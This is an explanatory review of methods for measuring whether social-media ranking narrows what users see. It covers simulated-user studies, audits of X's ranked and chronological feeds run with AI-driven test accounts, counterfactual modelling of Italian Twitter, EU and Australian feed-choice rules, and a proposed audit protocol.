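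In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by modelling two particular people. They recorded how the two watched 1,719 short videos, used software to interview them about their habits, and trained a model on the results to predict how long each person would watch a given video. They then ran the two resulting agents on new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and counted the different categories in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 interactions, the count had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

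Some decline is unsurprising because a platform has no information about a new account, so it starts with a general selection that almost any personalisation will narrow. The count also doesn't show whether the person cared about the missing categories. Leila benefits if ranking removes ten subjects that bore her, but is harmed if it removes cooking.

Real users' records show no such general decline, at least over a week. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compared the range of categories each person interacted with to the median user's. By this measure, narrowness stayed stable among people who watched at least three videos a day and increased among those who watched fewer. People who watch very few videos have little chance to see a new category, so that increase may have nothing to do with ranking.

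Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a user can get out of a bubble. Each agent watched 400 videos in character and then reversed its habits for another 400, skipping what it would have watched for a long time and lingering on what it would have skipped. The researchers compared the mix of categories before and after, on a scale where 0 means that the mix stayed the same and 1 means that the two have no category in common:

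| | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Second agent | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

On Bilibili, the first agent's share of comedy fell from 17.5% to about 6%, and music performances rose from outside its top ten categories to take the top two places. Zhao and colleagues conclude that escape from a filter bubble is possible but incomplete, and hardest for the second agent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

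Chance could explain much of that lowest score. If the videos fell into 100 equally common categories, two samples of 400 from an unchanged feed would differ by about 0.09 on this scale (a rough calculation made here). The second agent's reversal may therefore have had almost no effect on Douyin. The higher scores are also hard to interpret, because the feed might have changed anyway. TikTok users' main subjects change from day to day without any deliberate reversal. A second account with the same history that kept its old habits would show how much of the change came from the reversal. Kaplan and colleagues used copied accounts to make this kind of comparison on TikTok.

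The agents are also rough copies of the two people. The first person watched a video for 7.8 seconds on average, and the agent's predictions were off by an average of 5.1 seconds. The second person's average was 21.9 seconds, and the average error was 19.1 seconds, no better in seconds than that of an untrained language model. Leaving out the interview profile barely increased the first agent's error. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on viewing records, so the agents may have learned more about how people generally watch videos than about how these two differ.

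Simulated users are most useful for testing how software responds to a known interest, because no real person's core interests are known so exactly. They are less useful for predicting what happens to people over time. Variety on Bilibili had fallen after 800 interactions, which is less than three days of viewing at the average of 332 videos a day that Masood and colleagues' donors saw. An agent with a fixed personality also never gets bored with football, whereas a person who gets bored might start skipping it, which would change what the feed shows next.

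## Which comparison separates ranking from the user's choices

Suppose that 60% of the posts in Nora's feed are about her core interests, cycling and cooking. That doesn't show that ranking has narrowed the feed, because her friends may write about little else. Counts of friends and words have the same problem. Each becomes evidence of narrowing only when it differs from the figure for some other feed, and the cause depends on which feed that is. In this invented example, the share of posts about cycling and cooking rises in several steps:

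| Set of posts | About cycling or cooking |
|---|---|
| Everything on the platform | 5% |
| Everything her friends posted | 30% |
| The newest 20 posts from friends | 35% |
| Friends' posts in her ranked feed | 50% |
| Her whole ranked feed, including strangers' posts | 60% |
| The posts she clicks on | 75% |

Nora's choice of friends raises the share from 5% to 30%. Ranking her friends' posts raises it to 50%, and adding strangers' posts raises it to 60%. A researcher who compared her ranked feed with the whole platform would find a gap of 55 points and might attribute all of it to ranking, although 25 of those points come from her choice of friends.

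### What each comparison isolates

The best test of ranking compares the friends' posts shown in the ranked feed with an equal number of posts drawn at random from the candidate pool. The two sets then differ only in how the posts were selected.

Comparing the feed with the whole pool works equally well for shares, such as the core-interest share (CR), but badly for counts of friends or words, because the cut-off lowers those counts even without favouritism in the ranking.

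The answer can also depend on whether researchers count websites or individual links. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing, who worked on the 2015 Facebook study, gives an example from later Facebook data. When researchers grouped news by website and compared it before and after ranking, ranking seemed to push liberals and conservatives further apart, but it made no difference when they compared individual links. Messing prefers the result for individual links.

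Outsiders can collect the posts of everyone a user follows, but they can't reconstruct the pool of strangers' posts, which on X is potentially the whole service. Most studies therefore compare the ranked feed with the chronological feed, which the platform supplies. The chronological feed holds the user's friends constant but favours recent posts. If Ben works nights and posts at 3 a.m., and his friend Nora opens the app at 9 p.m., newer posts will usually have pushed his out of her first 20. The difference between the two feeds therefore shows the effect of replacing selection by recency with selection by the ranking algorithm.

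Comparing two users' feeds shows how much the feeds differ, but the users usually differ in both whom they follow and what they like. Test accounts can separate these two influences. If two accounts follow the same people and only one reacts to posts, a lasting difference between their feeds shows what the software learned from the reactions. If the accounts behave identically but follow different people, the difference comes from the follow lists. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) examined both influences together in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter’s Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, recording the ranked and chronological feeds of automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections.

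The remaining option is to compare a user's feed with the same user's feed at an earlier date. This fits the definition of a filter bubble as a loss of diversity over time, but the news, the user's interests and the people they follow may all have changed in the meantime. Michiels and colleagues (2023), in *How should we measure filter bubbles*, propose a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much several factors each contribute. A simple model of this kind (not the paper's own equation) would be:

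```
variety shown = user's usual level + b × weeks since joining
                + c × variety available that week
```

A negative *b* would mean that the feed narrows the longer someone stays, after allowing for weeks with less varied news. Michiels and colleagues found that the variety of topics recommended on two western European news websites fell slightly during the first weeks after people signed up. They found no evidence that political variety fell.

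A trend like this can't show by itself whether the software or the reader's changing taste caused it. According to Albert and colleagues, the study also compared personalised recommendations with popularity-based ones. A list of popular articles doesn't adapt to one reader's clicks, so any narrowing it shares with the personalised list must have a cause other than personalisation.

### An audit with 1,120 AI-run accounts

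*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compared X's two feeds within the same accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The researchers wrote 14 personas, with age, gender, location, education and political outlook drawn from census and survey data, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. The language model GPT-4o decided how each account behaved.

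Every account first chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. It then had eight sessions a day, four on each feed. For each post, the model could like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures in total. The researchers measured the difference between the feeds as an amplification ratio:

```
amplification = (share in ranked feed / share in chronological feed − 1) × 100%
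```

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% |

The ranked column is calculated here from the other two. Toxic posts have the highest ratio but rose by only 1.5 percentage points, while political posts rose by more than five.

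The ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts by 22.3% for left-leaning accounts and 24.5% for right-leaning ones, so X seems to have favoured these posts whatever the user's politics. Ranking hardly changed exposure to left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts but reduced it by 17% for right-leaning ones. It therefore shifted the feed towards the user's own politics only for right-leaning accounts.

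In a stricter test of personalisation, some accounts within each persona displayed a different age, gender or location while the model behaved exactly as before. Any consistent difference in their feeds therefore had to come from X's response to the profile. Averaged over all personas, no effect was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. But the effects differed between personas by more than chance would explain, which suggests that the same profile change can alter feeds in opposite ways for different kinds of user.

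Morosini and colleagues warn that their ratios capture the whole effect of switching feeds, because the ranked feed draws on unfollowed accounts and the chronological one doesn't. A researcher who knows which posts came from followed accounts can split the gap in two:

```
gap = (1 − u) × (F − C) + u × (S − C)
```

Here u is the fraction of the ranked feed that comes from strangers. F is the share of friends' posts in that feed that are of the relevant kind, S is the same share for strangers' posts, and C is the share in the chronological feed. By the same reasoning, nearly all of the political difference between the feeds in the 2020 Twitter audit came from strangers' posts. The 2024 logs include every author's name, so the same split should be possible with them.

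X partly shaped even the chronological feeds in this audit, since the accounts had picked friends from its suggestions and could follow more people while browsing the ranked feed. Morosini and colleagues expect any spillover between the feeds to make them more alike, in which case the true differences are larger than those measured. They also note that the accounts were new, the period was unusually political, and GPT-4o may react to posts differently from a person.

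The results don't include friends heard from, words seen or core interests. The data would also be sparse for measuring them over a long window. Two hundred thousand exposures is about 180 per account, or roughly one per scheduled session. The count may be low partly because X temporarily locked some accounts.

### A baseline for strangers' posts

A chronological feed can't serve as a baseline for strangers' posts, because it contains none. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) therefore built a baseline from other accounts. The study ran 120 test accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced set, and 30 followed nobody. None reacted to posts.

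Compared with the balanced accounts, both partisan groups saw more recommended posts from their own side and fewer from the other. The accounts that followed nobody saw a right-leaning selection by default. Posts from a few popular accounts made up much of what every group saw, most of all in the right-leaning group.

Ye and colleagues gave higher-ranked posts more weight because people see more of the top of a feed than of the bottom. They assumed that the top 20% of posts get 70% of the attention, a figure from research on how views are distributed among an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube. Since this figure doesn't measure how far people scroll on X, anyone who uses the method should check whether the results hold with other weights.

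Both audits covered November 2024, and their findings can both be true of the same account, although they seem to disagree. One found that ranking showed left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts, while the other found that these accounts saw less from the right. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 4% of a left-leaning account's chronological feed, 5% of its ranked feed and 12% of a balanced account's ranked feed. The share in the left-leaning account's ranked feed is then 25% higher than in its chronological feed and 58% lower than in the balanced account's ranked feed.

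The comparison within one account is better for separating ranking from choice, because it holds the follow list constant. The comparison with balanced accounts shows how far X extends a choice the user has already made. If Nora follows only left-leaning accounts and X recommends more of them, her choice and the software have both contributed, and the result cannot be attributed wholly to either.

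### Modelling a feed that nobody saw

Researchers can also estimate the effects of a chronological feed without showing one to users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* does this for Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer an option that doesn't use profiling.

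The model works in two stages. The exposure stage estimates which politicians' and news outlets' posts each user saw. It gives more space to accounts that post often and to accounts that similar users have retweeted. The engagement stage estimates how likely the user was to retweet each post they saw, based on the previous month. To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers change only the exposure stage. In the simulation, engagement is lower but more even, and the audiences of different accounts overlap more.

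The model predicted each month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, except in March 2020, during Italy's COVID-19 outbreak. However, the data don't record what anyone saw. If Ben never retweets a certain politician, he may have missed the posts or disliked them, and the model can distinguish the two only through its assumptions. The model also assumes that users never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so changing the feed in a simulation can't lead anyone to a new source. Its values for the spread of attention are only about half the real ones, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

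### When the comparison feed has changed too

All these comparisons take the supply of posts as given, so they miss the effect of ranking on what people post. Clementson uses this effect to explain how experiments can find little short-term persuasion even if ranking does serious long-term damage to the information available to everyone. His article is a commentary and doesn't measure how much posting has changed, but it identifies a real measurement problem.

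If Ben stopped posting about bread because only his cycling posts got likes, moving Nora to a chronological feed wouldn't bring the bread posts back, because most of Ben's readers would still have ranked feeds. Researchers would need the platform's cooperation to switch off ranking for most of his audience, for instance by assigning whole communities to one feed or the other, and would then have to wait for people's habits to change. An easier check is to measure the variety of the candidate pool every month. A decline would show that people are posting about fewer things, though it wouldn't show why.

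Companies also change the ranking itself. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that a Facebook experiment published in 2023 coincided with emergency changes the company made after the 2020 US election to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. Readers could wrongly conclude from the experiment that Facebook's ordinary ranked feed shows less misinformation than a chronological one.

Sometimes there is little or nothing to filter. If Nora's friends have written 12 posts and her feed has room for 20, any feed made only of friends' posts will show her all 12, whatever the order. With slightly more posts, two feeds must still overlap:

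```
smallest possible overlap = 2 × cut-off − posts in the pool
```

With Gottron and Schwagereit's published settings, an average simulated user receives about 24 messages per round, and the feed has room for 20. Any two selections of 20 must share at least 16 messages, so their CRs can't differ by more than 20 percentage points. Two feeds of 20 can be completely different only if there are at least 40 messages to choose from. (These limits are new calculations.) If a study finds no effect of ranking among people with few active friends, the reason may be that they received too few messages for ranking to make much difference.

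### Legal routes to a comparison

Europe and Australia are both giving users an alternative to the personalised feed, but comparing each alternative with the personalised feed measures a different effect. Europe's Digital Services Act requires at least one version of the feed without profiling, but it doesn't require chronological order, so a platform could comply by showing everyone the most popular posts. Comparing that feed with the personalised one would show the effect of personalisation but not of ranking, because both feeds would be ranked.

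Australia will require platforms to ask new and existing users over 16 whether they want recommended content by default or posts from the friends and creators they follow, according to AP's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). The proposal set a maximum penalty of 109.2 million Australian dollars. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that Parliament voted for the legal framework on 25 November 2026 and that the government announced a 12-month transition. If platforms may still rank the posts from followed accounts, comparing the two feeds will mainly show the effect of removing posts from accounts users don't follow.

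People who opt out will probably differ from people who don't, so comparing them would again mix the effect of ranking with the effect of users' choices. If a platform sent the notifications in stages and in random order, researchers could compare everyone who had received one with everyone who hadn't, regardless of who opted out.

Access to the platform's own records would be more useful still. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, so a researcher studying narrowing would need to connect it to one of these risks, such as harm to media pluralism. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues note that the platforms themselves have to assess and reduce such risks. The most valuable data to request would be a sample of candidate pools before ranking, including strangers' posts, since outsiders can't collect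 these pools.

### A protocol for one platform

The following plan is for X, where the same account can open both a ranked and a chronological feed. It combines the methods above with the corrections for friends, words and interests. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Recruit about 90 people with established accounts. By a standard formula, that gives an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between the feeds of 0.3 standard deviations. Before recording anything, ask each person to divide 20 imaginary posts among the subjects they want to see.
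2. Twice a day for 28 days, have a browser extension save the first 50 posts of both feeds. It should open them in random order, because X removes posts the user has already seen from the ranked feed. This gives 56 refreshes and 2,800 posts per feed for each person.
3. For each post, log the time, position, text and author, whether the user follows the author, and whether it is a repost or an advertisement. Leave out the advertisements. Save the follow list every day, along with the user's likes, replies and new follows.
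4. Collect everything that followed accounts posted in the 48 hours before each refresh. If the ranked feed often shows older posts from friends, lengthen this period until the pool includes nearly all of them.
5. Calculate the four quantities for the whole ranked feed, for the friends' posts within it, for the chronological feed, and for 1,000 random draws from the pool. Each comparison needs equal numbers of posts. If a ranked refresh contains 22 posts from friends, compare those with the newest 22 in the pool and with random draws of 22.

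The corrections differ for each quantity:

| Quantity | What to calculate | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| Friends heard from | Different friends per refresh, divided by the average for the random draws | Report the plain number of friends as well, in case some have stopped posting |
| Turnover | The same count over ten refreshes (five days), compared with the count for one | Use the same ten refreshes for every feed, and compare with the turnover of the random draws |
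| Words seen | Different words in random samples of 2,000 words from each feed | Leave out words such as "the", and count each language separately |
| Core-interest share | Share of posts on the subjects each person named at the start | Sort all posts into subjects once, and report the effective number of subjects too |

Researchers should average the differences between feeds within each person first and then across people. Otherwise 2,800 posts from one person would count as 2,800 independent observations. Morosini and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole personas for a similar reason, since 80 accounts with one persona are not 80 different kinds of user. Researchers should put people whose friends post too little for ranking to matter in a separate group. They should also choose the main measure in advance and note any change that X announces during the 28 days.

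This plan compares feeds at one stage of a user's history, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the feedback loop. To measure this, researchers could add pairs of new test accounts with identical follow lists. In each pair, one account likes posts on two assigned subjects and the other never reacts. If friends or subjects disappear faster from the first account's feed than from the second's, the reactions are the likely cause.

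A live experiment could show participants the same posts in random order. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to field experiments that change the order of a real feed.

The results then point to a cause. If friends' posts in the ranked feed come from far fewer people than in the random draws, ranking favours some friends over others. If friends' posts match the random draws but the whole ranked feed covers fewer subjects, the strangers' posts are responsible. If the pool covers only a few subjects, the narrowing happened before that day's ranking, because of who the user follows or what those people chose to post.
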